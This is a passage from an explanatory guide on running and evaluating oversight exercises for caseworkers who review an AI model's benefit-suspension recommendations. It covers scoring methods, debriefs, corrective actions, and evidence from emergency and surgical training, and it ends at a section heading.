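The formulas don't work if a group catches every error or overrules no correct recommendation, because z is infinite for rates of 0 and 1. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases of each kind. It lowers the first group's d′ from 1.47 to 1.38, so organisers should apply it to every group or to none. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance*, which scored doctors on 48 written cases, made a correction of this kind for every doctor because a few had no hits or no false alarms.

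The other problem arises when a caseworker passes the file to a reviewer instead of accepting or overruling the recommendation. Robson and colleagues advise recording inconclusive answers separately from forced choices. The agency can record escalations separately too, and also ask the caseworker what she would have chosen if no reviewer had been available. Silent errors also need a separate score, since there is no recommendation to overrule.

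### How little eight errors can show

The hit rate of 62.5 per cent comes from only eight chances to catch an error. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of long-run rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 31 to 86 per cent. Over the long run, the group might miss anywhere from about one error in seven to two in three.

Luck alone can produce large differences between sessions. A group that catches 62.5 per cent of errors on average would catch seven or eight out of eight in about one session in seven, and three or fewer about as often. If the agency ranked its teams on a single session, it might send its best team for retraining.

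The other scores are just as uncertain. A rough calculation puts d′ between 0.4 and 2.5 and c between −0.1 and 0.9, so the apparent leaning towards acceptance could be chance. The agency would need about 50 catches in 80 chances to narrow the interval for the hit rate to 52–72 per cent. Having ten people judge the same eight errors separately isn't quite equivalent, because all ten could miss the same very well-hidden error.

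A single session is still worth scoring because the organisers can examine each miss. If all three missed files showed high confidence on the screen, the organisers can test that pattern next time with a larger set of new files.

### Why trust ratings and agreement rates mislead

People can distrust a system and still do what it recommends. A questionnaire asking caseworkers how far they trust the model would be much cheaper than an exercise, but it would measure their attitude rather than their behaviour. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, students rated an assistant that had been wrong four times running at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice on the next question 61 per cent of the time. They had felt unsure about that question, and caseworkers are also most likely to rely on the model when they are unsure.

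Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) criticised AI systems for shallow reasoning and invented facts but still relied heavily on them.

Ratings still have some value. In most of the comparisons by Jones and colleagues, they matched what people did, and sometimes they distinguished good assistants from bad ones when participants' choices did not. A caseworker who rates the model 2 out of 7 may know something her managers should hear, but her rating can't replace a count of the errors she accepted.

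Computer logs also make it easy to calculate the *agreement rate*, which is how often people accept the system's recommendations. The first group accepted 31 of the 40 recommendations, an agreement rate of 77.5 per cent. A group that accepted all eight wrong recommendations and rejected nine correct ones would have the same rate. So a manager who sees the rate fall from 90 to 77.5 per cent can't tell whether caseworkers have become more or less careful.

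The agency wants *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure this. Eight reported agreement rates and eight reported how often people switched to the AI system's answer, but neither figure accounts for whether the advice was correct. Many of the studies also counted *over-reliance*, accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance*, rejecting correct advice. The first group's 3 misses are over-reliance, and its 4 false alarms are under-reliance.

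Even those counts don't show why a caseworker accepted a wrong suspension. She may have had the right answer and changed it because of the model's advice, or she may have reached the same wrong answer by herself. Two newer measures separate these cases by comparing the decisions people make before and after they see the advice. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who were wrong at first switch when the advice is right.

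Suppose the first group had judged each file before seeing the model's recommendation:

| Situation | Files | What the group did next | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group right, model wrong | 6 | Kept its answer 5 times | Relative self-reliance: 83% |
| Group wrong, model right | 10 | Switched 6 times | Relative AI reliance: 60% |

On the other two files with a wrong recommendation, the group had already made the same mistake as the model. So the group gave up a correct answer to follow the model only once, and the other two misses came from difficulty reading the files. This group would probably benefit more from practice with tenancy agreements and bank statements than from warnings about automation bias.

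Asking the agency's caseworkers to decide first changes the task, though, because they normally see the recommendation as soon as they open a file. Deciding before they see it may itself reduce over-reliance. The organisers could ask for a first decision on half the files and compare the number of errors caught in each half. Little evidence shows how these measures perform with experienced staff, since 20 of the 22 studies used people without relevant expertise. The measures also suit yes-or-no recommendations better than, say, a drafted report that is mostly right.

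### Checking the observers

Some entries in the observers' notes, such as the time of a phone call, require little judgment, but others depend on who is observing. One observer may count "hm, odd" as a voiced doubt, while another may count only a full sentence.

To check how consistent the scoring is, the organisers should have two people rate the same material independently. Suppose two observers read the group's 40 written reasons and mark whether each refers to something in the claimant's file. They agree on 32 of them, or 80 per cent. That figure overstates their consistency, because each observer said yes to 28 of the 40, or 70 per cent, and if they had assigned those answers at random, they would still have agreed 58 per cent of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

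*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For comparison, in the study by Jones and colleagues, two of the researchers separately coded 140 conversations for features such as flattery and false statements. Their fifty codes were too narrow for the final analysis, so the team merged them into broader features before calculating agreement. For most features, kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.86, with a median of 0.62. For misleading statements it was only 0.36, and Jones and colleagues interpret those results cautiously.

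A low kappa often means that the definition is vague. Observers are likely to disagree about whether someone "gave a good reason", but should disagree much less about whether they "named a document in the file". The observers can compare notes afterwards and settle their differences, as CISA recommends, but they should calculate kappa from the ratings they made before they talked. If they still disagree after a definition is rewritten, the organisers should drop that rating or report both observers' figures.

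## Debriefing and turning findings into changed rules

The invented benefits agency knows from its observers' notes that seven suspensions took effect after the duty manager had ordered a hold. It doesn't yet know why, or who should fix the problem. The participants can work out much of this in the debrief if they discuss what happened rather than how the session felt.

### Working back from the timeline

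*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a *hot debrief* immediately after an exercise, to capture first reactions, and a *cold debrief* a few weeks later, when people have had time to reflect. The agency should settle the facts in the hot debrief, because people soon forget what they knew at a particular minute. It can choose remedies in the cold debrief, after the IT staff have reviewed the logs.

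QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for American child welfare agencies, describes a common agenda. The group starts with the purpose and ground rules, then discusses what people expected to happen, what happened, what went well and why, and what to improve and how. The group ends by summarizing the key points.

To establish what happened, the facilitator puts the observers' times on the wall and asks participants to correct them. FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) lists this technique, *event reconstruction*, among its methods for analysing an exercise. The facilitator then picks one moment and asks what each person knew at the time. In the agency's session, he picks minute 24, when the supplier's reassuring email arrived:

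| Person | What they had, or could have found | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | A tenancy agreement that contradicted the model | Rejected that suspension, but didn't tell the duty manager about the agreement until minute 31 |
| Duty manager | The postcode counts and the supplier's email | Took "all systems normal" to mean that the addresses were right |
| IT specialist | A change log that mentioned the overnight address file | Checked the status page, which showed no faults, and never opened the log |

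The duty manager ordered a hold 14 minutes after she answered the phone, but only two minutes after she heard about the tenancy agreement. The hold might have come ten minutes earlier if the caseworker had mentioned the agreement in the first call, whereas telling the duty manager to be more decisive would do little to shorten the delay.

### Judging a decision apart from its outcome

The group should judge the main decisions before the facilitator reveals the ground truth. Once everyone has heard about the old address file, it will seem obvious that somebody should have found it.

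At minute 33, the duty manager knew that the day's list included 60 people from two postcodes, where four would be normal. The agency estimates that each wrongful suspension does 4,000 euros of harm, so 56 would do 224,000 euros of harm. A two-hour hold costs 2,500 euros, so it was worth ordering if she thought the chance that the extra 56 suspensions were all wrong was above about 1 per cent. If she thought it was 5 per cent, she would expect 19 out of 20 such holds to be unnecessary, but ordering them would still be sound. Ordering the hold was a good decision even though seven suspensions still went out.

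An unsound decision can also turn out well. A caseworker who rejected all sixty recommendations without opening a file would be right 48 times, but she would also reject a recommendation that correctly flagged fraud. In the agency's session, one caseworker did this with the fourteen claims from a single address and missed the bank account they shared.

### Finding the cause

The facilitator and the group then trace each failure to a cause that the agency can do something about:

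| Cause | Question for the group | Example from the session | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's skill | Would most trained colleagues have got this right with the same file and the same time? | A caseworker missed the shared bank account | Practice with feedback |
| A missing right | Did someone know what to do but lack the authority or the login? | Nobody could end the hold while the director was on a plane | A change to the decision-rights map |
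| A badly set threshold | Did staff follow every rule and still miss the problem? | The model recommended nobody from a new estate, and no rule required anyone to ask why | A new or different trigger |
| The system's design | Did someone take the right action without getting the intended effect? | Seven suspensions went out despite the hold | A change to the software |

Groups may be too quick to blame a lack of skill, because a training course is easy to arrange and no manager has to give up power. The agency can check by giving the same file to five caseworkers who weren't in the session. If four of them also miss the bank account, the first caseworker's skill is not the problem. The account number may be on a page that caseworkers don't have time to open.

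Explaining some failures takes several rounds of asking why. The seven suspensions went out because caseworkers had accepted them before the hold. The hold didn't stop them because the software blocks only new acceptances. The software works that way because the people who specified it thought of a hold as a way to stop the queue and didn't ask what would happen to claimants already in it. The agency can change the software now and have a caseworker review the next specification.

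This kind of work is formally called *root cause analysis*. FEMA's exercise programme recommends it, but *Using root cause analysis (RCA) to facilitate corrective actions* cites research from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showing that organisations seldom complete it. One reason is a lack of guidance on how to do it.

AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from an American healthcare research agency, tells teams to reinforce what went well too. The no-blame rule still applies, but a caseworker's agency can record that she missed the bank account, since otherwise nobody would offer her practice. It should not add that she was careless, because the observers couldn't know that.

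### How well debriefs work

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 individuals or teams. They counted a session as a debrief only if it met four conditions:

- Participants worked things out for themselves instead of just receiving feedback.
- The purpose was to learn, not to appraise anyone.
- The discussion was about specific events.
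- The information came from more than one source.

Emailing caseworkers their scores would not have counted, and neither would a performance review.

Debriefed groups did better than comparison groups by 0.67 standard deviations on average, or by 0.54 without three studies that had unusually large effects. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the first figure as an improvement of about 25 per cent. This corresponds to moving from the middle of the comparison group to about its 75th percentile, so it doesn't mean that a caseworker will catch 25 per cent more errors.

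The effect was larger when the debrief and the measurement concerned the same thing. Debriefs aimed at improving the team had an effect of 1.20 on team performance but only 0.41 on individual performance. Much of this gap came from the unusual studies, and without them the effect on team performance falls to 0.55. Debriefs had an effect of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, but only two samples lacked a facilitator. The average debrief took 18 minutes, and longer ones were not measurably better. But the studies averaged about three sessions, so the agency should not expect as much from one.

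A later meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur had partly different results. According to QIC-WD's summary, the amount of structure made no difference. Reviews of a team's performance worked better when the team led them, while reviews of an individual's performance worked better when a content expert did. Objective records, such as documents or a video, generally helped, whereas Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found little benefit from video and similar aids. It seems reasonable for the agency to let the duty manager's team run much of its own discussion with the call log in front of it. After a decision lab, an experienced colleague can go through each caseworker's missed files with her.

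The evidence is positive but weaker than the number of studies suggests. Many of the studies in the earlier meta-analysis did not assign people to groups at random, and studies with subjective measures found nearly twice the effect of those with objective ones. ACU, an Australian university, rates that meta-analysis as only modest evidence because the studies varied in quality and their results differed widely. Debriefs also did not improve performance overall in *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, in which psychology students held reviews in fixed groups over a semester.

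Even a large effect on performance would not change the organisation itself. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only measures of how well people or teams performed, and 40 of their 46 samples involved simulated tasks. After a good debrief, the agency's caseworkers may mention a tenancy agreement in the first call. But the software will still let accepted suspensions through, and caseworkers who join next month will have missed the session. To fix these problems, someone has to change a rule, a right or a system.

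### Writing an action that someone can check

After a session like the agency's, a tired group might agree to "improve communication and strengthen human oversight of the model". This goal is uncontroversial but too vague for anyone to tell when it has been met. Putting up a poster for the caseworkers would arguably satisfy it.

A *corrective action* is a specific change that someone has to make because of a finding. FEMA wants corrective actions to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The agency, which held its session on 3 March, turns three findings into these actions:

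| Finding | Action | Owner | Deadline | Budget | Test that would prove it done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven suspensions accepted before the hold still took effect | Make a hold stop every suspension that has not yet taken effect | Head of IT | 14 April | 18,000 euros | In a copy of the system, staff accept twenty invented suspensions and order a hold an hour later. None takes effect. |
| Nobody could end the hold without the director | Name the head of quality as his deputy for restarts, and give her the login | Chief executive | 10 March | 500 euros | With the director unreachable, she receives the evidence and either restarts a copy of the system or refuses, with reasons, within thirty minutes |
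| Nobody asked why a new estate had no recommendations | Alert the duty manager when an area that averages at least ten recommendations a day has none | Head of data analysis | 31 March | 3,000 euros | An analyst removes one area from a practice list. The duty manager gets an alert within an hour and asks IT to explain it. |

The agency does not make the duty manager the deputy for restarts, because she could then both pause and restart the model. As with the cluster rule, the number in the last action determines how often false alarms occur. An area that averaged ten recommendations a day would have none by chance about once in 22,000 days, while one that averaged two would have none about once a week.

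The first action costs the most, but if all seven suspensions had been real and wrong, they would have caused 28,000 euros of harm. This action also leaves the fault in place for six weeks, so the agency needs a stopgap until 14 April, such as having IT staff remove accepted suspensions from the payment run by hand whenever someone orders a hold.

FEMA's exercise programme, HSEEP, publishes a template for such plans, the *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020). It requires the writer to state the problem separately from the remedy. This is useful because a group that records "caseworkers need training" as its finding has already stopped looking for other causes. The template has columns for the responsible organisation, a contact, and start and completion dates, but none for a budget or for proof that the change works. An agency using it should add both.

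Precise findings make it easier to choose precise actions. *Improving emergency preparedness of subnational vaccine stores in Ukraine* covers exercises at 18 stores between July and October 2025, in which observers used a checklist prepared in advance. They found that some stores had no agreement for servicing their equipment and that limited curfew permits hindered a quick response. A manager can see from these findings what to arrange, which would be much less clear from a general recommendation to prepare better for emergencies.

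### Where follow-through breaks down

Even a well-written action may never be carried out. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, reviewed 31 exercises they ran with health departments in 13 American states from 2003 to 2006. Most concerned a disease outbreak or a biological attack. Participants often didn't know whether the local department, the state department or the hospital had to collect laboratory samples. In a few places, police officers were surprised to learn that they had to transport the samples.

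Departments fairly consistently found gaps that an earlier exercise or a real event had already revealed. They had not fixed these gaps because they lacked time or did not know how. Dausey and colleagues responded by ending each exercise with a ranking of the problems and a first plan for dealing with up to three of them. The researchers never exercised the same department twice, so they can't say whether the departments that made plans fixed more. They had the impression that departments performed better in later years, but those were different departments, and the whole country was working on its preparedness at the time.

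Almost two decades later, health managers in Iran described similar problems and some less innocent ones. Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies*, interviewed 23 managers with experience of disaster exercises. One said that even when people documented the results, they archived them and nobody tried to address the weaknesses. Another had seen a good exercise reveal a system's faults, but the organisation repeated it a year later without considering the results. Managers were replaced before they could pass on what they knew. Money set aside for exercises went to pay off debts, and some senior people regarded the exercises as a performance.

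These interviews can't show how common each problem is, even in Iran. But they suggest that a better template would not be enough, because an organisation that wants an exercise mainly for show has no reason to fix the faults. The agency's chief executive can show she is serious by approving the 18,000 euros before the cold debrief ends.

For that to happen, someone who controls the money has to attend. *A Knowledge Management System for health emergencies* explains that the World Health Organization's reviews after disease outbreaks usually include potential funders for this reason. Chambers and colleagues similarly recommend involving people who can carry out the improvements, and describe exercises in which participants drafted the action plan during the session. Their evidence is thin, since ten of the 15 studies they reviewed evaluated a single exercise and only six reported enough detail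 to satisfy more than half of the quality criteria. The 15 also include the study by Dausey and colleagues, so that study and the review do not independently support the same advice.

Someone also has to track the actions after everyone has gone back to work. FEMA gives this job to an action plan manager or an "accountable tracking body", which stays in touch with the owners and reports on progress and any shortage of resources. The *Corrective Action Program* from Tennessee's emergency management agency (TEMA) calls for tracking actions until completion and for a system to validate completed actions. At the benefits agency, the tracker should not own any of the three actions and should watch each test herself. Otherwise, the head of IT may report the first action as complete because the supplier has delivered the software, even though nobody has tried ordering a hold.

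### Who receives the report

FEMA's *After-Action Final Report* says the report's recommendations should go to all stakeholders, with assignments, a timetable and a follow-up schedule. The caseworkers should receive the action list because they took part and will notice first if nothing changes. The supplier needs the finding about the address file, and the oversight board needs the overdue actions as well as the completed ones. Individual scores should go only to the person concerned and her trainer, as the facilitator promised at the start.

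The report is harder to write if the fault lies with the most senior participant. The director of operations approved a map that gave only him the right to restart the model and named no deputy. A facilitator who works for him may describe this as "an opportunity to clarify roles". Before the session, the organisers should agree that any finding about a participant will also go to someone more senior who isn't taking part. The director's findings would go to the chief executive, and the chief executive's to the chair of the board.

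The facilitator can tell the director about the finding privately before the group meets. He can then raise it himself, which would probably make it easier for a caseworker to admit a mistake of her own. The director may correct the facts but not delete the finding. An outside facilitator may find this conversation easier. Dausey and colleagues had the impression that people with no personal stake in local relationships were valuable when giving feedback, although they never ran an exercise without such people.

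Managers may also worry that a claimant's lawyer will ask for the report. Courts in many countries can order an organisation to disclose relevant documents, and a public agency may also have to release them under freedom-of-information law. Some communications with lawyers are protected, but the rules vary, so the agency should take legal advice before the session. The HSEEP template has a space on each page for a protective marking, which staff can use to see how to handle the document, but the marking may not keep the report out of court.

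The writers should stick to what people saw and did, avoid guessing at legal fault, and label the scenario as invented so that no reader mistakes the seven suspensions for real ones. They should not make the findings vague to protect the agency. A clear report with three completed actions would show a court that the agency found a fault and fixed it. An empty completion column would look much worse, because it would show that the agency knew about the fault and left claimants exposed to it. If a dispute over a real suspension has begun or seems likely, nobody should delete the notes.

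### When to repeat the exercise

Chambers and colleagues found that more guidance is needed on what should trigger an exercise. Practice also varies. According to *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*, about half of the first 15 countries assessed in a European review of health preparedness regularly ran simulation exercises.

The agency can test a single action without repeating the whole session. The head of quality can try her new login on 10 March. A full exercise makes sense once all three actions have passed their tests, because changes can interfere with each other. If a hold now stops every accepted suspension, for example, the head of quality will have many more cases to consider before she restarts the model.

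After that, the agency should run an exercise at least once a year, and sooner if it replaces the model, changes supplier, appoints a new duty manager or alters the checks around the recommendations. HMRC would have had reason to run one when it moved the payroll check after its pilot. The next scenario should involve a different fault but test the same rights and thresholds. The organisers could schedule it for a week when the director is actually on leave.

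## Whether exercises change organisations

If the benefits agency's second exercise goes better than its first, the staff may have become better at overseeing the model, or only at doing exercises. Someone has to look at their everyday work to find out which.

Researchers often sort the evidence on training into four levels, which Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959. *Reaction* is what participants thought of the session, and *learning* is the knowledge or skill they gained. *Behaviour* is what they do differently at work, and *results* are the effects on what the organisation produces. Only evidence of behaviour or results can show *transfer*, which means that people use what they practised in their ordinary work.

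Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A caseworker may enjoy an exercise but learn nothing, or learn the rule about postcodes but have no time to apply it. Even if she phones the duty manager sooner, claimants are no better off unless the manager acts.

### What evaluators usually measure

Two reviews show that studies rarely evaluate behaviour. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies of tabletop exercises about incidents with more casualties than emergency services can normally handle. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* (de Rooij, Belfroid and colleagues, 2020) covered courses and training as well as exercises. A study can count at several levels of evaluation.

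| Level | What it could mean at the benefits agency | Mass-casualty tabletops (13 studies) | Infectious-disease training and exercises (62 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Caseworkers rate the session 4.6 out of 5 | 10 | 45 |
| Learning | They can say when to phone the duty manager | 10 | 45 |
| Behaviour | They phone her sooner about real cases | 2 | 9 |
| Results | Fewer people wrongly lose their payments | 3 | 4 |

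Eight of the 13 mass-casualty studies also scored how well people performed during the exercise. Prashanth and colleagues put these scores in a separate category, between learning and behaviour, because good performance in a simulation may not carry over to real work. The hits and false alarms from the agency's decision lab belong in that category too.

The 13 exercises fell into three types. In *algorithm rehearsal* (two studies), individuals practised a fixed procedure, such as sorting casualties by urgency. In *scenario-based decision training* (seven), teams made decisions together under pressure. In *systems integration testing* (four), people worked on coordination between organisations. Only the systems integration studies measured behaviour or results. The reviewers sorted the studies partly by the outcomes measured, so this doesn't show that systems integration exercises change more.

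All the findings on behaviour and results come from three studies. In Sweden, Zimmerman and colleagues followed 16 doctors after a course in disaster medicine. Some took on new roles, such as preparedness coordinator for their department, and their organisation ran further courses and kept revising its contingency plans. In Connecticut, Cicero and colleagues ran an exercise about a school bus crash and used a two-year follow-up to develop measures of how ready hospitals were to treat injured children. These are real changes, but they don't show that anyone handled an emergency better. Only the third study, from Manchester, looked at a real attack.

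The larger review has more studies of behaviour, but they are weak. None of the nine had a control group, and most relied on participants' accounts of their own conduct. For example, six weeks after an online course on mass vaccination clinics by Peddecord and colleagues, 44 per cent of respondents said they had changed, or intended to change, their department's emergency planning. But fewer than 18 per cent of participants responded. If none of the others made or intended changes, the figure for all participants was below 8 per cent.

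A study of community clinics by Fowkes and colleagues is more encouraging. The clinics' emergency plans scored 37 per cent for completeness before the exercises, 46 per cent just afterwards and 74 per cent at a later follow-up, so most of the improvement came after people had gone back to work. Fowkes and colleagues caution that their participants were highly motivated. A complete plan may also still fail in an emergency. De Rooij and colleagues also found that participants in most tabletop and simulation exercises didn't report a statistically significant improvement in their own skills, whereas those in training courses did.

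### A real attack two months after an exercise

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment. The region's health services had held two exercises that March. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop with about 400 imaginary casualties. Exercise Socrates, a week later, simulated a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport in real time. Ambulance staff had to distribute 187 simulated casualties among hospitals, which had to plan their care.

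Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks. Nearly all of these workers had responded in Manchester, and the researchers also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders. Of the 86 surveyed, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

People who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared by their training than those who had not. This was the only significant difference in 18 comparisons. Participants did not rate their own performance significantly higher, and they were no more likely to say that their role had been clear.

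The exercises may only have made people more confident. Or they may have helped everyone, including staff who had missed them, and a survey that compares colleagues with each other can't detect a shared benefit. During the exercises, the region had tried out an unfinished plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. According to one interviewee, managers would not have used the plan on the night of the bombing if Exercise Socrates hadn't given them confidence in it. Because managers used it, ambulance controllers didn't have to phone each hospital to ask how many patients it could accept. Staff who had taken part in the exercises also guided colleagues who hadn't.

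Some interviewees described specific changes. One had learned to keep space in the operating theatres for head injuries and said, "I am very clear that I behaved differently that night". Others had fixed blood supply problems that the exercise had revealed.

Participants valued Socrates, the real-time exercise, more than Elsa. Of those who attended only Socrates, 19 of 20 said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with two of the five who attended only Elsa. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and Elsa was mainly for commanders, while most survey respondents did hands-on work. Still, the difference gives the benefits agency some reason to have caseworkers handle files and make phone calls as well as discuss them.

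Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings when they call them "strong objective evidence". The findings rest on self-reports collected months later, and people who found the exercises useful may have been more willing to respond. Three of the five researchers also worked in Public Health England's emergency response department when the exercises took place, though not on the teams that delivered them.

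The study is most relevant to oversight that involves several teams. Like the casualty plan, the agency's arrangements for holding all suspensions depend on people who may never have worked together. But the agency's staff have to notice a fault while the screen shows 97 per cent confidence, whereas nobody in Manchester had to work out that something was wrong. The attack also came only two months after the exercises, and one responder doubted that the training would have worked as well after six months. The agency's model may run for years before it fails badly.

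### Team training and deaths after surgery

Results are easier to measure when many organisations receive the same training at different times. The US Veterans Health Administration introduced training for surgical teams across its hospitals over about two years. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had started the programme with 34 that had not, using data on 182,409 operations.

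Each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge each other about safety risks and to hold checklist-guided briefings before each operation and debriefings after it. The hospitals prepared for two months beforehand, and the trainers coached them by phone for a year afterwards.

| | Deaths per 1,000 operations at the start | Deaths per 1,000 operations at the end | Fall in annual deaths |
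|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the programme | 17 | 14 | 18% |
| Hospitals still waiting | 15 | 14 | 7% |

Without the waiting hospitals, the programme might have received credit for the whole 18 per cent. But both groups ended at the same rate, and the hospitals in the programme may have improved more partly because they started with more deaths, since unusually high rates tend to fall towards the average anyway. Managers set the order according to schedules and how ready the hospitals were, not at random. Paddock, reporting on the study for Medical News Today, noted that the hospitals in greatest need might have gone first.

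Neily and colleagues partly answer this. The training team didn't have the mortality data when it set the order. When the researchers matched hospitals with similar starting points, mortality still fell about 50 per cent more in those in the programme. Each additional quarter of training and coaching was also associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. The programme probably helped, but we can't say by how much.

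Later evidence is less clear. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, describes a trial by Duclos and colleagues that randomly assigned groups to team training. Deaths fell in both trained and untrained groups, with no significant difference between them. The estimate was so uncertain that the training could have been very helpful or quite harmful, and the reviewers blame flaws in the trial's methods. In another study in the review, by Forse and colleagues, the death rate fell from 2.7 to 1 per cent nine months after training but rose to 1.5 per cent a year later.

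The surgical teams practised something close to what the agency's caseworkers need, because a nurse who challenges a surgeon faces much the same difficulty as a caseworker who tells a busy duty manager that the model is wrong. But the original programme used lectures, group work and videos, and the Veterans Health Administration added simulation only later, according to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website. The hospitals also had to make briefings part of their routine. The study therefore supports a package of training, new rules and coaching, but it can't show what a scenario exercise would achieve by itself.

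Research on newborn care also shows why the measures that accompany training matter. *Effectiveness and sustainability of neonatal resuscitation training programs in reducing neonatal mortality* reviewed programmes that teach health workers to help newborns breathe. Of the 22 studies that measured deaths in health facilities, 16 found a significant reduction. In the other six, staff became more skilled but deaths did not fall significantly. The reductions were largest where training came with mentoring, quality improvement and equipment, although most of the studies were observational and can't prove what caused the reductions.

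None of this research involved overseeing an AI system or followed how an organisation handled a real AI error after an AI-oversight exercise. The expectation that such exercises change organisations therefore rests on analogy with hospitals and emergency services, and on laboratory results on individuals.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, the UK government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. More than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health service, local emergency planning groups and prisons. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

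The exercise, held a little over three years before Covid-19 reached the UK, was good at finding problems. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, it produced 22 detailed lessons, including that the health service and social care could not expand quickly enough. Its conclusion was that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

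The government set up a process to follow up the findings. A subcommittee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017, and a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board began work in March. But nobody at the subcommittee's meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion. The board's work plan also left out three matters the subcommittee had raised, including whether to encourage non-essential workers to stay at home.

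In August 2017, the official in charge of civil contingencies warned that the programme lacked resources. The deadline for the work slipped from early 2018 to early 2019. The subcommittee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he found the arrangements reassuring because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". The follow-up process therefore reassured the responsible minister even though the work was behind schedule. The same could happen at the benefits agency if its director knew that someone was tracking corrective actions but never asked how many had passed their tests.

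Many people who needed the findings did not receive them. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which plan for emergencies in their areas, had taken part. The Local Government Association obtained the exercise report only after another organisation went to court in 2020.

Officials could have acted on every lesson from Cygnus and still been unprepared for a new virus that they might have contained, because the scenario was too narrow. It began in the seventh week of the pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the virus at the start. No UK exercise before Covid-19 had tested lockdowns, mass contact tracing or mass testing.

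The contrast with Manchester suggests that organisations are more likely to act on lessons they can apply quickly and on their own. Skryabina and colleagues distinguish *single-loop learning*, which corrects a particular process, from *double-loop learning*, which also questions the policies and assumptions behind it. They saw clear signs of single-loop learning in Manchester but fewer of double-loop learning. Hospital staff could fix a problem with blood supplies themselves within weeks, whereas many of the lessons from Cygnus required money and cooperation between departments, over years when no pandemic forced anyone to act.

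The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that exercise reports had become "an end in themselves". It recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, it also recommends that governments set out their findings within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six, and keep all these documents in one shared archive. A published plan makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a board stops meeting. In its June progress update, the UK Government (2025) marked a recommendation about preparedness reports as closed, but not the ones about holding regular exercises and publishing their lessons.

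### Planting errors in ordinary work

Emergency services may wait years for an event that tests what they practised, but the benefits agency can measure its caseworkers' behaviour as soon as they return from an exercise, because its model makes 1,200 recommendations a day.

The agency can plant cases containing deliberate errors in the daily queue and count how many the caseworkers reject or escalate. If a caseworker accepts one, the agency has to intercept it before it affects anyone. Two separate barriers are safer than one. The software can divert planted cases before they reach the payment system, and someone outside the casework team can compare the list of planted cases with the day's payments and letters. The agency should test both barriers before the trial begins and stop the trial if either fails.

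The person who keeps the list also needs to be reachable at all times. Otherwise, the duty manager might pause every suspension, or phone the regulator, because of an error the agency had planted. Staff should know from the start that planted errors will appear during the year, but not when. If the agency announced this only after the exercise, the announcement could make people more careful, which would look like an effect of the exercise.

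### Training the offices at different times

The agency can compare caseworkers who have practised with those still waiting, in ordinary work as well as in a decision lab. Suppose its forty caseworkers work in four offices. The agency trains one office every two months, in an order drawn by lot, and plants errors in all four offices throughout.

Suppose the first office holds its exercise in February:

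| | Planted errors caught in January | Planted errors caught in March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office that has had the exercise | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Offices still waiting | 50% | 62% | +12 points |

The best estimate of the exercise's effect is 8 percentage points, not 20, because the waiting offices also improved, perhaps after a newspaper story about wrongful suspensions. The estimate may be too low if caseworkers in the first office told the others what they learned, which could easily happen if the offices shared a building.

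Observers can help assess how well a caseworker explains a problem on the phone, which planted errors don't show. In *The effect of teamwork training on team performance and clinical outcome* (Morgan, Hadi and colleagues, 2015), two trained observers watched 72 complete operations at a UK hospital, some before a one-day teamwork course and some after it. Staff in two operating theatres took the course, and a third theatre served as the comparison. The agency's observers could listen to calls to the duty manager in the same way. People may be more careful when someone is listening, but that should affect the trained and comparison groups alike.

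### How many planted errors the agency needs

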